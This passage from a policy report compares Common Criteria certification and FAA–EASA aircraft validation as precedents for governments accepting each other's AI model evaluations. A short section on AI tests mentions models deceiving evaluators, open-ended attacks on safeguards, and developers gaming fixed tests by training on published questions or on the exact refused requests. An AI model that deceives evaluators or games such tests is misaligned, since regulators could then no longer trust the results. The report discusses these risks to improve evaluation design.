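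Strict rules, however, could leave too few evaluators. *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, warned that credentials could artificially limit the supply of evaluators if they were too stringent or if too few bodies controlled them. Adan and colleagues looked at eight evaluations with African evaluators and found that none documented all of AEF-1's minimum conditions, though they add that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

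The European Union hasn't settled the matter either. In June 2026, the European AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be when developers hire them under the code of practice for general-purpose models. An evaluator trying to qualify in Europe at that point would have had to guess some of the Office's eventual requirements.

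### Could government institutes vouch for each other?

Governments might prefer to have their own institutes check one another instead of using private accreditation. The institutes couldn't accredit other evaluators while testing models themselves, because ISO/IEC 17011 doesn't allow an accreditation body to offer the services it accredits. But they could borrow the method of peer evaluation. Staff from the Japanese institute might spend a week at AISI, read the records of past tests and watch a new one. They would also need to check security, since evaluators must be able to contain what they test, as AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) on its July cyber tests showed.

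This would work only if the visitors knew the job well enough to notice mistakes, and some institutes have had much more practice than others. Adan and colleagues used the published reports of the International Network's three joint testing exercises, held between November 2024 and July 2025, to record what each of the ten members had done. The institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Among the other members, Australia ran tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran them in the third. The reports document no model runs by Kenya or Canada.

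Kenya's part grew over time. In the second exercise, its staff annotated and analysed the models' answers in Kiswahili, and in the third they also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Even then, a lead institute ran Kenya's tasks, and the scoring followed the leads' framework. Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but the researchers found no public record that it has dedicated computing power.

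The reports may describe the leading institutes' work more fully, so the other members may have done more than the reports show. Adan and colleagues also point out that Canada, a rich country, may have chosen its role. An institute can be very good at designing tasks or judging answers in its own languages without running models.

For mutual recognition, it matters whether an institute can repeat a test when it doubts the result. The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation won't consider an accreditation body that has relied on other bodies' assessments instead of completing a full cycle of its own assessments. Judging by the published record, Kenya and Canada couldn't yet qualify under a comparable rule for AI. They could still accept British or American results, but largely on trust, and Britain and the United States would have few Kenyan or Canadian results to accept in return.

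## Why do countries recognise only some Common Criteria certificates?

Common Criteria is an international standard for examining the security of IT products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Several governments wrote it together in the 1990s so that companies wouldn't have to satisfy a different security standard in each country. According to Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*, 36 countries had joined the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) by August 2025. Under the arrangement, a certificate issued in one member country can count in all the others.

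Common Criteria certification is probably the closest precedent in product safety for AI evaluation. The products are largely software, the testers have to think like attackers, and intelligence agencies run some of the national schemes. From 2000, member countries recognised certificates up to the fourth of seven assurance levels, but since 2014 they have recognised certificates above the second level only for certain classes of product.

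### From security target to certificate

Suppose an American company makes a firewall, which blocks unwanted traffic between computer networks, and wants to sell it to government agencies in the United States and Japan. Since July 2002, American agencies have generally had to choose evaluated security products for systems that handle classified information, so the company has a strong reason to get a certificate.

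The company first writes a security target, which describes the firewall's security functions, the threats they should counter and the setting in which the firewall will operate. The company may also claim conformity to a protection profile, a document that fixes the security requirements for one class of product. Without a profile, two firewall makers can describe their products differently, so a buyer has to read both security targets to learn what each certificate covers.

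The security target also names an assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which sets how thoroughly a laboratory will examine the product. Evaluators examine a firewall's security functions more thoroughly for EAL4 than for EAL2, but a firewall certified at EAL4 doesn't necessarily have more of them.

Next, the company hires a laboratory, usually a private business with ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation and a separate licence for security evaluations. Its evaluators read the design documents, test the firewall and look for ways to break in. They send a detailed technical report to the national certification body, which monitors evaluations as they happen. In the United States this body is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), run by the National Security Agency. If the certification body agrees with the laboratory, it issues the certificate and publishes a summary. The Japanese agency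 can then buy the firewall without a second evaluation.

The certificate confirms only that the product met the claims in its own security target. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review of the American scheme by Congress's auditors, found that a company could remove a flawed function from the evaluation and had to fix flaws only in the functions that remained. A buyer who needed the removed function would learn nothing about it from the certificate.

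### What an evaluation cost

American laboratories reported in the mid-2000s that an EAL2 evaluation cost $100,000 to $170,000 and took four to six months, while an EAL4 evaluation cost $300,000 to $750,000 and took one to two years. Nine countries were issuing certificates in early 2006, and a separate EAL4 evaluation in each would have cost at least $2.7 million in total at those prices. A company could have paid less by reusing its documents, but recognition clearly saved a lot of money.

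The laboratories' figures probably understate the delay. GAO noted that laboratories counted from the day they signed the contract, while companies counted from the day they decided to seek a certificate. Preparing the documents took about six months on average before testing could begin. Daniel Kent, who managed systems engineering for Cisco's sales to the US government, said 10 to 18 months was common and products could be obsolete by the time they were approved, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (2006). Ten of the 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products complained that the versions on the official list weren't the latest.

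NIAP officials told the auditors that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But NIAP hadn't systematically collected data on the flaws, partly because the laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with their customers. So it had little evidence on whether an EAL4 evaluation found enough additional flaws to justify the extra year.

The scheme was also short of validators, the experts who checked the laboratories' work. NIAP lost about ten of them in the 2005 fiscal year, and training a replacement took one to two years. By February 2006, 142 products were in evaluation. Although private laboratories did the testing, the government still needed its own experts to decide whether to trust the results.

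### What the members agree to

The United States, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom signed the first arrangement in 1998. Thirteen countries took part in its successor, CCRA's *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000). The current version was ratified by 26 countries in September 2014. It narrows what members recognise but keeps most of the earlier rules.

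The stated aims of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement include ending the burden of duplicate evaluations. Some members issue certificates, while others only accept them. A country without its own laboratories or certification body can therefore benefit, but it must rely entirely on other countries' work. In early 2006, 13 of the 22 members were in that position.

Existing members must unanimously agree to admit a new one. A country that wants to issue certificates must also undergo a shadow certification, in which experts from other members watch its certification body's staff certify a real product. All the members must then agree to accept the body. They reassess each certification body at least every five years. Accreditation bodies assess each other in much the same way, but these assessors are government specialists in IT security.

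The 2000 text of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement allowed private organisations to act as certification bodies, but the 2014 version excludes purely commercial ones. SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), a European agreement with the same exclusion, explains that recognition depends on trust between governmental organisations as well as compliance with standards. Private companies may still run the laboratories.

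A member can refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with the member's own law, in particular if it wants to use the product to protect classified information. In that case, the refusal applies only to that use. The arrangement isn't legally binding, so a company can't sue a government for ignoring its certificate. If two members can't settle a dispute over a certificate by discussion, either may stop recognising the certificate.

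The arrangement has continued even as countries have changed roles. Singapore left in 2015 because it couldn't staff its programme adequately, rejoined a year later as a member that only accepted certificates, and began issuing them in 2019. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates that year, though it still accepts those issued elsewhere. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, and that few British companies or buyers wanted certificates.

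### Why recognition shrank in 2014

The members had begun to reconsider the arrangement well before they changed it. In a vision statement, its management committee said that ordinary commercial products should become more secure without costing much more or reaching buyers much later (CCRA, 2012). The committee also proposed collaborative protection profiles to make evaluation results comparable and reproducible.

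A technical community writes each of these profiles. It includes government agencies, manufacturers and laboratories from several countries. They agree on the security requirements for a class of product and how evaluators should test products against them. The member countries would normally recognise a certificate based on such a profile. For a product without a profile, they would recognise the evaluation only up to EAL2.

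A collaborative profile could include activities up to EAL4, but only if the technical community showed that different national schemes could reproduce them. A certificate claiming conformity to the profile couldn't include anything deeper. Countries that wanted more could set national requirements or make separate agreements with one another.

All the members supported collaborative profiles. Two members, unnamed in the statement, objected to the EAL2 limit for other products. The committee planned further workshops to persuade them, and two years later all 26 members ratified an arrangement that included the limit. They gave themselves until September 2017 to finish the transition.

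The table shows the effect, along with the rules of the European agreement.

| Level | What the evaluation involves | Recognised worldwide from 2000 | Recognised worldwide since 2014 | Recognised under the 2010 European agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Tests against a specification and a check of the manuals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EAL2 | Some examination of the product's structure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
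| EAL3 | Checks on development methods and the maker's own tests | Yes | Only for activities in a collaborative profile | Yes |
| EAL4 | Closer study of the design and an independent search for vulnerabilities | Yes | Only for activities in a collaborative profile | Yes |
| EAL5 to EAL7 | Increasingly rigorous design analysis, for higher-risk uses | No | No | Only in agreed technical fields |

A certificate above the limit still has some value abroad. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from the German information security agency (BSI), explains that members treat the deeper parts of an evaluation as if they had been done at the highest level the arrangement covers. If a German laboratory evaluates a product at EAL5 without a collaborative profile, Japan would count the result as EAL2. A Japanese agency could still choose to read the German report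 and rely on more of it.

### How much depended on the evaluator's judgement

The method for rating attacks shows why results at the higher levels were hard to reproduce. When evaluators find a possible attack, they give it points for the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and access to the product it would require. They add up the points, and a higher total means a harder attack.

Under version 3.1 of the evaluation method, the easiest practical attack on an EAL4 product had to score at least 14. Suppose an evaluator in Germany finds that the easiest attack on a firewall would take a month (4 points), using restricted design information (3), easy access to the product (1) and standard equipment (0). The evaluator thinks only an expert could do it, which adds 6 points, so the total is 14 and the firewall passes. An evaluator in Canada agrees on everything else but thinks a proficient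 attacker could do it, which adds only 3 points. The total is then 11, and the firewall fails.

At EAL2 the threshold was 10, so the firewall would pass on both evaluators' scores. A similar disagreement could change an EAL2 result if the scores were closer to 10. Evaluators also have to find an attack before they can score it, and a laboratory that misses one might pass a product that a better laboratory would fail.

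The 2000 arrangement acknowledged that even carefully written criteria couldn't cover every eventuality and that evaluators would often need to use expert judgement. The members planned to deal with this by developing "mutual understanding and trust in each other's technical judgement and competence". By 2012 they were no longer willing to rely on that trust for evaluations up to EAL4 of every kind of product.

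Gerald Krummeck, who headed a German evaluation laboratory, inferred that some countries had stopped trusting others' certificates at the higher levels. In atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), he argued that the committee was trying to use very specific profiles to make up for weak laboratories. He thought products differ too much for any checklist to cover them. He was willing to accept different verdicts from two good evaluators, as from two judges, provided each gave reasons that others could follow and challenge.

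The vision statement doesn't mention distrust, so Krummeck's explanation is an inference. It fits the rule that collaborative profiles could go above EAL2 only with evidence of reproducibility. But a reader pointed out in reply to him that cost and delay were real problems too, and added that the new approach still left evaluators some freedom in searching for vulnerabilities.

Krummeck's own company, atsec (2013), later took the other side, arguing that it makes little sense to have evaluators follow a vague calculation of attack potential when the people writing a profile can design tests for the specific technology. A firewall profile can specify which malformed messages to send and how the firewall should respond. Laboratories in different countries can then run the same test, although they may not think to try an attack that the profile leaves out.

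The United States had also moved in this direction. NIST's glossary entry *Evaluation Assurance Level* notes that NIAP switched to a programme based on protection profiles. American buyers therefore had less use for a foreign EAL4 certificate, whatever they thought of the laboratory that did the evaluation.

### How European countries kept the higher levels

The European agreement, known as SOG-IS after the group of senior officials that created it, had eight signatories in 2010. They recognised one another's certificates up to EAL4 without requiring a collaborative profile, and could recognise higher levels in two agreed technical fields. These were smart cards and similar devices, and hardware with a protective casing, such as payment terminals.

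A certification body had to prove additional competence before the others would accept its high-level certificates in one of these fields. The members also worked on shared documents about attack methods, and qualified bodies had to use those documents. So the Europeans partly standardised the evaluators' judgement, but only for a narrow range of products and among specialists who dealt with each other regularly. Smart-card evaluators in France and Germany could discuss the same attack and compare how they would score it. Such discussions would be much harder to organise for every kind of software in 36 countries.

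Within the European Union, the EUCC scheme has replaced this agreement. It began to apply on 27 February 2025 and has two levels, "substantial" and "high", based on how capable an attacker the product should resist. EU law requires all 27 member states to recognise the certificates, so a government has less freedom to reject one than under the worldwide arrangement. Private certification bodies can issue certificates at the substantial level, but those at the high level must come from a national authority or a body it authorises. Evaluations against the strongest attackers are still mostly confined to the two established technical fields.

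France and Germany also recognise each other's certificates from a shorter kind of evaluation, in which experts have a fixed amount of time to examine a product. The *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement*, published by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, commits the participants to keeping the level of assurance comparable and building trust in each other's technical judgement. These evaluations depend heavily on how well the experts use their time, so the agreement shows that two countries can recognise each other's judgement-based tests, at least when they know each other's work well.

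### What happens when the product changes

A Common Criteria certificate applies to a particular version and configuration of a product. When the company releases an update, it can have the whole product evaluated again or ask the certification body to consider only the changes.

For the second option, the company writes an impact analysis that lists every change and explains its effect on the evidence from the original evaluation. If the certification body agrees that the effect is minor, it adds a maintenance report to the certificate without a new evaluation. Correcting a manual or changing the colour of a menu would normally count as minor. Adding a security function or claiming a higher assurance level would be a major change, which requires re-evaluation, though the laboratory can reuse earlier results that still apply. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one.

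When a company fixes a security flaw in a certified product, releasing the fix quickly protects customers, but the fixed version may not have a certificate for some time. An agency that insists on using the certified version could end up running software with a known flaw.

Maintenance also doesn't show whether the product can withstand attacks invented since the original evaluation. The members addressed this partly by limiting how long certificates last. Since June 2019, certificates more than five years old have moved to an archive unless the certification body has extended them.

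These rules would be hard to apply to a frontier model. GAO observed that evaluators may need to examine less of a product if a small number of modules carry out its security functions. The company can then argue that a change elsewhere doesn't affect those functions. A neural network has no comparable modules, and further training can alter behaviour that the developer didn't intend to change. Under the Common Criteria approach, a model would probably need re-evaluation almost every time it was retrained.

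Changes around the model are easier to separate. If a developer replaces the filter that screens users' requests but does not change the network, an earlier test of what the model can do without safeguards should still be valid. Evaluators would have to test the safeguards again. A government relying on foreign results would need to know exactly what had changed, but developers often describe updates only in general terms.

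Cloud services cause similar difficulties because their operators can update them at any time. A Common Criteria working group published its first guidance on evaluating products in the cloud only in February 2024. Most people use frontier models as cloud services.

### Which AI tests could governments specify in advance?

The worldwide arrangement recognises deeper examinations only where a group of experts has described them well enough for laboratories in different countries to repeat them. Some AI tests would meet that condition fairly easily. Governments could agree on a set of biology questions, the exact prompts, the number of attempts and the marking scheme. They could do the same for hacking exercises in which the model has to retrieve hidden text from a computer, since software can check whether the model succeeded. They could also count how often a model refuses dangerous requests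 from a fixed list.

Other tests depend mainly on what the evaluator thinks of trying. A person attacking a model's safeguards looks at each refusal and decides what to ask next. Getting a model's best performance on long hacking tasks may take weeks, and each improvement depends on how the model failed the time before. Evaluators checking whether a model is deceiving them have to read its transcripts and decide whether it was lying, confused or following an odd instruction. Governments could specify how much time and access evaluators get, but not every step they should take.

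| AI test | What governments could fix in advance | What depends on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about biology | Questions, attempts and marking | Whether the questions reflect real danger |
| Short hacking exercises | Network, tools and definition of success | How much to improve the model's tools |
| Refusal of listed requests | Requests and grading rules | Borderline answers |
| Open-ended attacks on safeguards | Time, access and reporting | Nearly all of the attack |
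| Search for deception | Some of the scenarios | What to investigate and how to interpret it |

The tests in the last two rows resemble a high-level search for vulnerabilities more than a checklist. An agreement limited to fixed tests would exclude them, so each country might still want to do the most expensive work itself.

Fixed AI tests are also easier to game than firewall tests. A manufacturer that designs its product to meet the firewall profile generally gives buyers the security functions they wanted. But a developer that trains a model on published biology questions may raise its score without changing how much the model could help someone planning an attack. The developer could also train the model to refuse the exact requests in the test but still answer similar ones. Governments would therefore have to keep some questions secret, replace them regularly, and share them with foreign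 institutes they trust not to leak them.

Writing a profile can take a long time, too. Governments had agreed the basic security requirements for application software by March 2016, but the technical community took another six years to publish the first version of its profile, *cPP APP SW* (AppSW-iTC, 2022). Other profiles were much quicker. The first ones, for drive encryption, firewalls and other network devices, came out less than six months after the new arrangement took effect. Even six months is a long time in AI, given that Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 after about ten weeks. A profile for AI would have to describe a kind of test that could also be used on later models.

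Judgement matters less when an evaluator finds a flaw. If the British institute discovers a way past a model's filters, its American counterpart can check by trying the same prompts, however much skill it took to find them. If the British team finds nothing, the Americans have to decide whether the filters were strong or the team missed something. A Common Criteria certificate raises the same problem, because it depends partly on evaluators not finding a serious flaw. Governments could therefore start by accepting one another's reports of flaws, which require relatively little trust, and still run their own tests when a foreign institute reports that a model appears safe.

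The European agreements are a better model for those negative results than the worldwide one. The British and American institutes already know each other's work from their joint tests. They could agree on a narrow field, such as attacks on biological safeguards, share their methods and use peer evaluation in that field. Each new country would then have to show that it could do the same work before the others relied on its results.

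## How do aviation authorities rely on each other's approval of an aircraft?

When Boeing sells an airliner to a European airline, both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have to approve the design. The FAA certifies it, and EASA then decides how much of the FAA's work to examine again. For an Airbus, the two agencies swap roles. They rely on each other's expert judgement far more than the members of the worldwide Common Criteria arrangement do, and they have detailed rules on when one may re-examine the other's work. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, showed how this reliance can go wrong.

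### What the two sides agreed

The United States and the European Community, now the European Union, concluded their aviation safety agreement on 30 June 2008. According to EASA, it came into force on 1 May 2011 and doesn't apply to Norway, Iceland, Switzerland or Liechtenstein, which belong to EASA but not to the Union.

Under FAA and EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, the exporting country's agency certifies the design and issues a type certificate, which covers every aircraft built to that design. The importing agency then validates the design by conducting its own, usually narrower, review before issuing its own certificate. The agencies revise these procedures every few years. Revision 7 took effect on 18 November 2023 and an amendment to it on 10 June 2025, according to FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*.

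American and European safety rules are similar, but each set is stricter in places. The FAA therefore checks a Boeing against both, much as an American certifier checks a radio against Japanese rules. If the FAA and its European counterpart disagree about what a rule means, the agency whose rule it is decides.

Each agency also recognises the other's system for delegating work to industry, so when EASA relies on an FAA finding, an engineer employed by Boeing may have made that finding.

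### Three routes to approval

The procedures sort every design and every later change into one of three routes.

| Route | What the importing agency does | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Nothing; the exporter's approval is enough | Minor changes, repair designs, standard equipment, and Basic changes that need no new certificate | None, as there is no application |
| Streamlined validation | Issues its own certificate without examining the design | Basic changes that need a new certificate; most new piston engines and propellers | 15 working days for a change, 20 for a new type |
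| Technical validation | Examines selected aspects of the design | New aircraft types and Non-Basic changes | Depends on the project |

The agencies call a project "Non-Basic" if it has some feature that might justify a second review, such as new technology, and "Basic" otherwise.

### How a new airliner gets validated

A new type of aircraft is always Non-Basic. Suppose Boeing designs one and wants to sell it in Europe. It can ask for validation once the FAA's work is finished or well advanced, or it can ask for both approvals at the same time. A concurrent project lets EASA point out European requirements while Boeing can still change the design cheaply.

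The FAA sends EASA an application package that describes the aircraft, how Boeing will show that it meets the rules, any exemptions, and all novel or unusual features. EASA has ten working days to acknowledge the package and 30 to ask for anything missing.

EASA's specialists then meet Boeing and the FAA to learn how the design works and the assumptions behind the tests. After these meetings, EASA completes a work plan listing the areas it will examine. It can list only areas covered by the Non-Basic criteria and leaves everything else to the FAA. Under the procedures, the FAA is to challenge anything EASA adds outside the criteria.

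Even within a listed area, EASA's staff need a reason, approved by their managers, to ask for a test report. One acceptable reason is that the issue is new to EASA and requires judgement. Another is that a product with similar features has had an accident.

EASA's pilots usually fly a new type late in the project. They look for problems nobody could have spotted earlier, learn how the aircraft handles and work out what training pilots will need, but they aren't supposed to repeat the FAA's tests. Once EASA has finished its review and the FAA has certified the aircraft, the FAA states in writing that the aircraft also meets the European requirements. EASA then issues its own type certificate.

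Aviation agencies recognise even each other's most demanding work, whereas the Common Criteria members limited how deep an evaluation they would recognise. The importing country's aviation agency must justify every extra check it makes.

### How the agencies sort later changes

An airliner may stay in production for decades, and its manufacturer keeps changing it. The importing agency accepts minor changes without seeing them. A minor change is one that has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength or reliability. The exporting agency checks each major change against ten criteria and classifies it as Non-Basic if it meets any of them.

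Several criteria cover new technology, a novel use of existing technology, and a new way of showing that the design meets the rules. Another applies if an agency has to write a special condition because the existing rules don't fit some feature. A redesigned bracket of the same weight and strength would probably count as minor. Software that moves part of the tail in a way no earlier aircraft did would probably be a novel use of existing technology, and therefore Non-Basic.

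The importing agency can't cite its staff's inexperience with a technology as a reason to repeat the exporting agency's review. Technology counts as new only if it is new to the importing agency as a whole, so managers are expected to brief a team that hasn't worked with it before.

Each agency also publishes a list of Safety Emphasis Items, subjects it takes a special interest in for a whole class of aircraft. EASA's list for large American aircraft includes the use of multicore processors and how manufacturers classify the hazard of running off a runway. The FAA has a similar list for European airliners. An agency may list a subject because the rule is new, because the agencies interpret the rule differently, or because accident data point to a risk. When an agency is confident that the other understands its interpretation, it can move the item to a second part of the list, where items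 don't trigger a review. The agencies want the lists to get shorter over time.

The exporting agency decides whether a project is Basic. If the importing agency disagrees, it must still proceed on that decision and can only mark the project for a later audit. EASA therefore depends on the FAA to notice when something in a Boeing aircraft is new, and the FAA depends heavily on Boeing to point it out.

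### Audits and the oversight board

Managers from both agencies sit on a Certification Oversight Board, which runs the procedures and settles disputes that project staff and their superiors can't. The board reviews figures every year, including how many projects were Basic and how long approvals took. For Non-Basic projects, the importing agency also records the hours its staff worked and, for new types, the hours its pilots flew.

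The agencies collect these figures to see whether importing authorities are becoming less involved, which is an agreed goal. The figures don't include safety problems that a lighter review missed, so a board that relied on them alone could mistake a dangerous loss of scrutiny for progress.

The audits partly make up for this. Every year the importing agency examines the documents for a sample of the approvals it accepted without review. It also samples streamlined validations to check that the exporter correctly classified them as Basic. If the files raise doubts, its staff can visit, and the board can arrange for each agency to observe the other's internal audits. The agencies use the results to revise procedures and train staff. An audit isn't supposed to reopen an approval unless it uncovers an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules.

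The agencies must also tell each other about significant changes to their organisations, including changes in what they delegate to industry. If the FAA planned to delegate much more of its work, for instance, EASA could ask to renegotiate the procedures.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Boeing applied to certify the first 737 MAX on 30 June 2012, and the FAA approved it on 8 March 2017. The FAA treated the aircraft as a change to an existing design and amended the type certificate it had issued for the original 737 in 1967.

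The MAX's new engines affected how it handled. To meet the handling rules, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for certain high-speed manoeuvres and extended it to low speeds during flight testing. MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

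Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move just over one degree in that time, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. EASA grounded the aircraft in Europe on 12 March, a day before the FAA did so in the United States.

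The FAA then asked an international panel to review how it had certified the flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former head of the American accident investigation board, chaired it. The other 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China, Brazil and the European Union. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, delivered its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, on 11 October 2019.

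### What the FAA had left to Boeing

American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to make certification decisions on the agency's behalf. The panel found that the FAA initially let Boeing's certification unit accept about 40 percent of the project's certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that the aircraft met the rules. The FAA delegated more of these plans as the project went on. It at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own staff, but later delegated those too.

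Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, with only two technical staff for each Boeing programme. Some of the office's staff were new to the work. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made decisions for the FAA.

Most aviation authorities delegate, and the panel accepted that even extensive delegation could be safe if the authority was sufficiently involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The relevant facts were scattered across several documents, and different FAA teams had heard different parts. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it didn't update some of the documents for the FAA. The panel believed that if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS, Boeing would probably have had to make the design safer.

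Pilots knew even less about MCAS. Its description was removed from the draft flight crew manual during certification, so the FAA board responsible for pilot training couldn't properly assess what pilots needed to learn.

American government auditors reached a similar conclusion in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. They found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. An audit that only checked whether the FAA had followed its procedures might therefore have found little wrong.

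The rules for changed aircraft also had a gap, because they focused review on the parts that had changed and the parts affected by those changes. The angle sensor was the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS didn't affect it, so the rules gave reviewers no clear reason to examine it again. But MCAS now depended on that sensor, and both crashes appear to have involved the combination of the two. The panel recommended that reviewers also examine unchanged parts that could affect the new ones.

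### What foreign authorities had checked

EASA had validated the MAX under Revision 5 of the procedures. The Joint Authorities Technical Review mentions that the FAA, EASA and EASA's Canadian counterpart had each reviewed how Boeing guarded against design errors. None of the three agencies had blocked the aircraft's approval.

EASA said in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) that MCAS had not been adequately highlighted to it as a novel or critical function. This is plausible, because the FAA's own specialists hadn't had a clear picture of MCAS to pass on, though the explanation also suits EASA, which had approved the aircraft itself. EASA could safely limit its review to parts of the design only if someone told it which parts deserved attention.

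EASA's director, Patrick Ky, blamed the way the FAA had delegated the assessment. He told members of the European Parliament that this wouldn't happen in Europe, according to AINonline's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019). He acknowledged that EASA's 800 staff couldn't examine every software analysis by companies such as Airbus in detail, but insisted that they had to see everything critical to safety. European certification therefore relies on manufacturers too, so an importing agency is partly choosing which manufacturer's engineers to trust.

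### Europe's own review

EASA set four conditions for letting the 737 MAX fly again: it had to understand the two accidents sufficiently, it had to approve Boeing's design changes itself, it had to complete its own wider design review, and pilots had to be adequately trained. EASA would not approve the design changes on FAA findings alone, according to Fox Business' *Europe will not rely on FAA decision about 737 Max safety*. The wider review covered displays, alerts and the autopilot as well as MCAS, according to Bloomberg News' *EU pledges in-depth review of Boeing Max before approving return* (2019).

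EASA (2020) said that about 20 experts worked on the MAX for about 20 months. If they all worked full-time, that was around 33 person-years of work on one aircraft that the agency had already approved. EASA's pilots flew the aircraft in Vancouver because of pandemic travel restrictions, and simulated failures in Boeing's simulator. They found that the MAX remained stable even without MCAS, although it needed the software to comply fully with the rules.

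The review found a second way the stabiliser could move on its own, through damage to a bundle of wires between the cockpit and the tail. EASA concluded that the original certification should have eliminated this risk, and Boeing had to separate the wires. EASA's simulator tests also confirmed that one emergency procedure gave pilots too much to do, so Boeing rewrote it. Boeing agreed to improve the angle-of-attack system later.

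EASA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX on 27 January 2021, after the American, Canadian and Brazilian authorities. AINonline's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that Patrick Ky, EASA's executive director, said the agency had done all its testing itself, in the air and in the simulator. That was nearly true, but a footnote in EASA's report shows that it relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure, because its pilots couldn't get enough time in Boeing's simulator.

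### How validation changed afterwards

Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA and EASA had been steadily reducing how much the importing authority reviewed. In September 2017, six months after the FAA approved the MAX, they signed Revision 6 of their implementation procedures, which extended acceptance to all repair designs and made it easier to validate piston engines and propellers, according to Aviation Today's *EASA, FAA Sign Reach Milestone in Validation Improvement Road Map* (2017). Patrick Ky, EASA's executive director, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the agreement had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in FAA-approved projects, and that EASA would now be more independent.

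The written rules still provide for relying on the exporting agency's approval. Revision 7 keeps the three routes, lets the exporting agency decide what is Basic, and is meant to reduce the importer's involvement. The amendment that the FAA and EASA signed in June 2025 mostly deals with the paperwork for spare parts, but it also restates that importers accept some major changes without any review.

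EASA seems to have changed how it uses those rules. The aviation training company Sassofia (2026) wrote that EASA is now much more involved in new Boeing projects such as the 777X, especially in flight controls, cockpit electronics and the way pilots interact with the aircraft. That is only one company's account, but the procedures allow such a change. An accident on a similar product is a reason to read the exporter's test reports, and each agency chooses its own Safety Emphasis Items. EASA could therefore examine the areas that had gone wrong on the MAX more closely and continue to rely on the FAA for the rest.

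### How close aviation is to frontier AI

Aviation is the closest match to AI in who makes the product and who checks it, although Common Criteria evaluations are more like AI tests in what the testers do. A few companies make nearly all large airliners, and a few develop the leading AI models. Both products are too complex for an outsider to examine completely. In both fields, government staff do some of the testing themselves but also depend on the maker to explain the product.

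Governments could divide the work of AI evaluation in the same way. Under a lead-evaluator scheme, for example, the American institute, CAISI, could take the FAA's role for American models. The UK AI Security Institute could publish its own list of emphasis items, such as safeguards against biological weapons, test those itself and accept American results on other subjects. CAISI and the developer would then know in advance what the UK institute wanted to examine.

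Europe exports Airbuses and the United States exports Boeings, so each side's aviation agency needs the other to treat its manufacturer reasonably. That gives both a reason to cooperate, although governments can also use approvals as leverage, as in the dispute over Canadian aircraft. Recognition of AI evaluations would be more one-sided, because most of the leading Western AI models are American, and Britain and the European Union would usually be the importers.

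The MAX case also suggests that governments should be careful about relying on developers to identify what is new in a model. Boeing's engineers had designed MCAS and knew what it was for, but the information still didn't reach EASA in a useful form. An AI developer may not know about a new ability until someone finds it in testing. The list of novel features in its application would then omit the ability a foreign government most needed to know about.

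Sorting updates would be difficult for a similar reason. Suppose a developer gives an unchanged model access to the internet and a tool for running code. Under a rule that covered only the changed parts, evaluators might test the new tool but not the model, even though the danger comes from what the model can do with the tool. The angle sensor on the MAX was safe enough until Boeing connected it to software that could push the nose down. Such an update would probably invalidate earlier tests of what the model can do, though tests of what it knows may remain valid.

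Aviation authorities have also shared rules for decades. The FAA and EASA can publish lists of the differences between their standards because both have detailed standards to compare. Britain would have to write requirements for AI models before CAISI could certify that a model met them.

Aviation authorities can use accident data to check whether their approvals are working. In the five years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review, there was about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. Because crashes were so rare, two within five months involving a new aircraft model were a clear warning. Governments have no comparable accident rate for frontier AI models, and the catastrophes they most want to prevent haven't happened. An AI institute that relied too much on a foreign test might not discover its mistake for years, or might discover it through a catastrophe.

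AI models are also replaced much faster than aircraft are approved. The FAA took four years and eight months to approve the first MAX, even though it was a version of an existing aircraft. Mythos 5.1 had a successor after about ten weeks, or 50 working days, and EASA may take 30 working days just to ask for documents missing from an application. In a similar arrangement for AI, both institutes would have to test the same model at the same time from the start and share what they find, as the British and American institutes did with two models in 2024.

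## Can a country accept foreign test data and still decide for itself?

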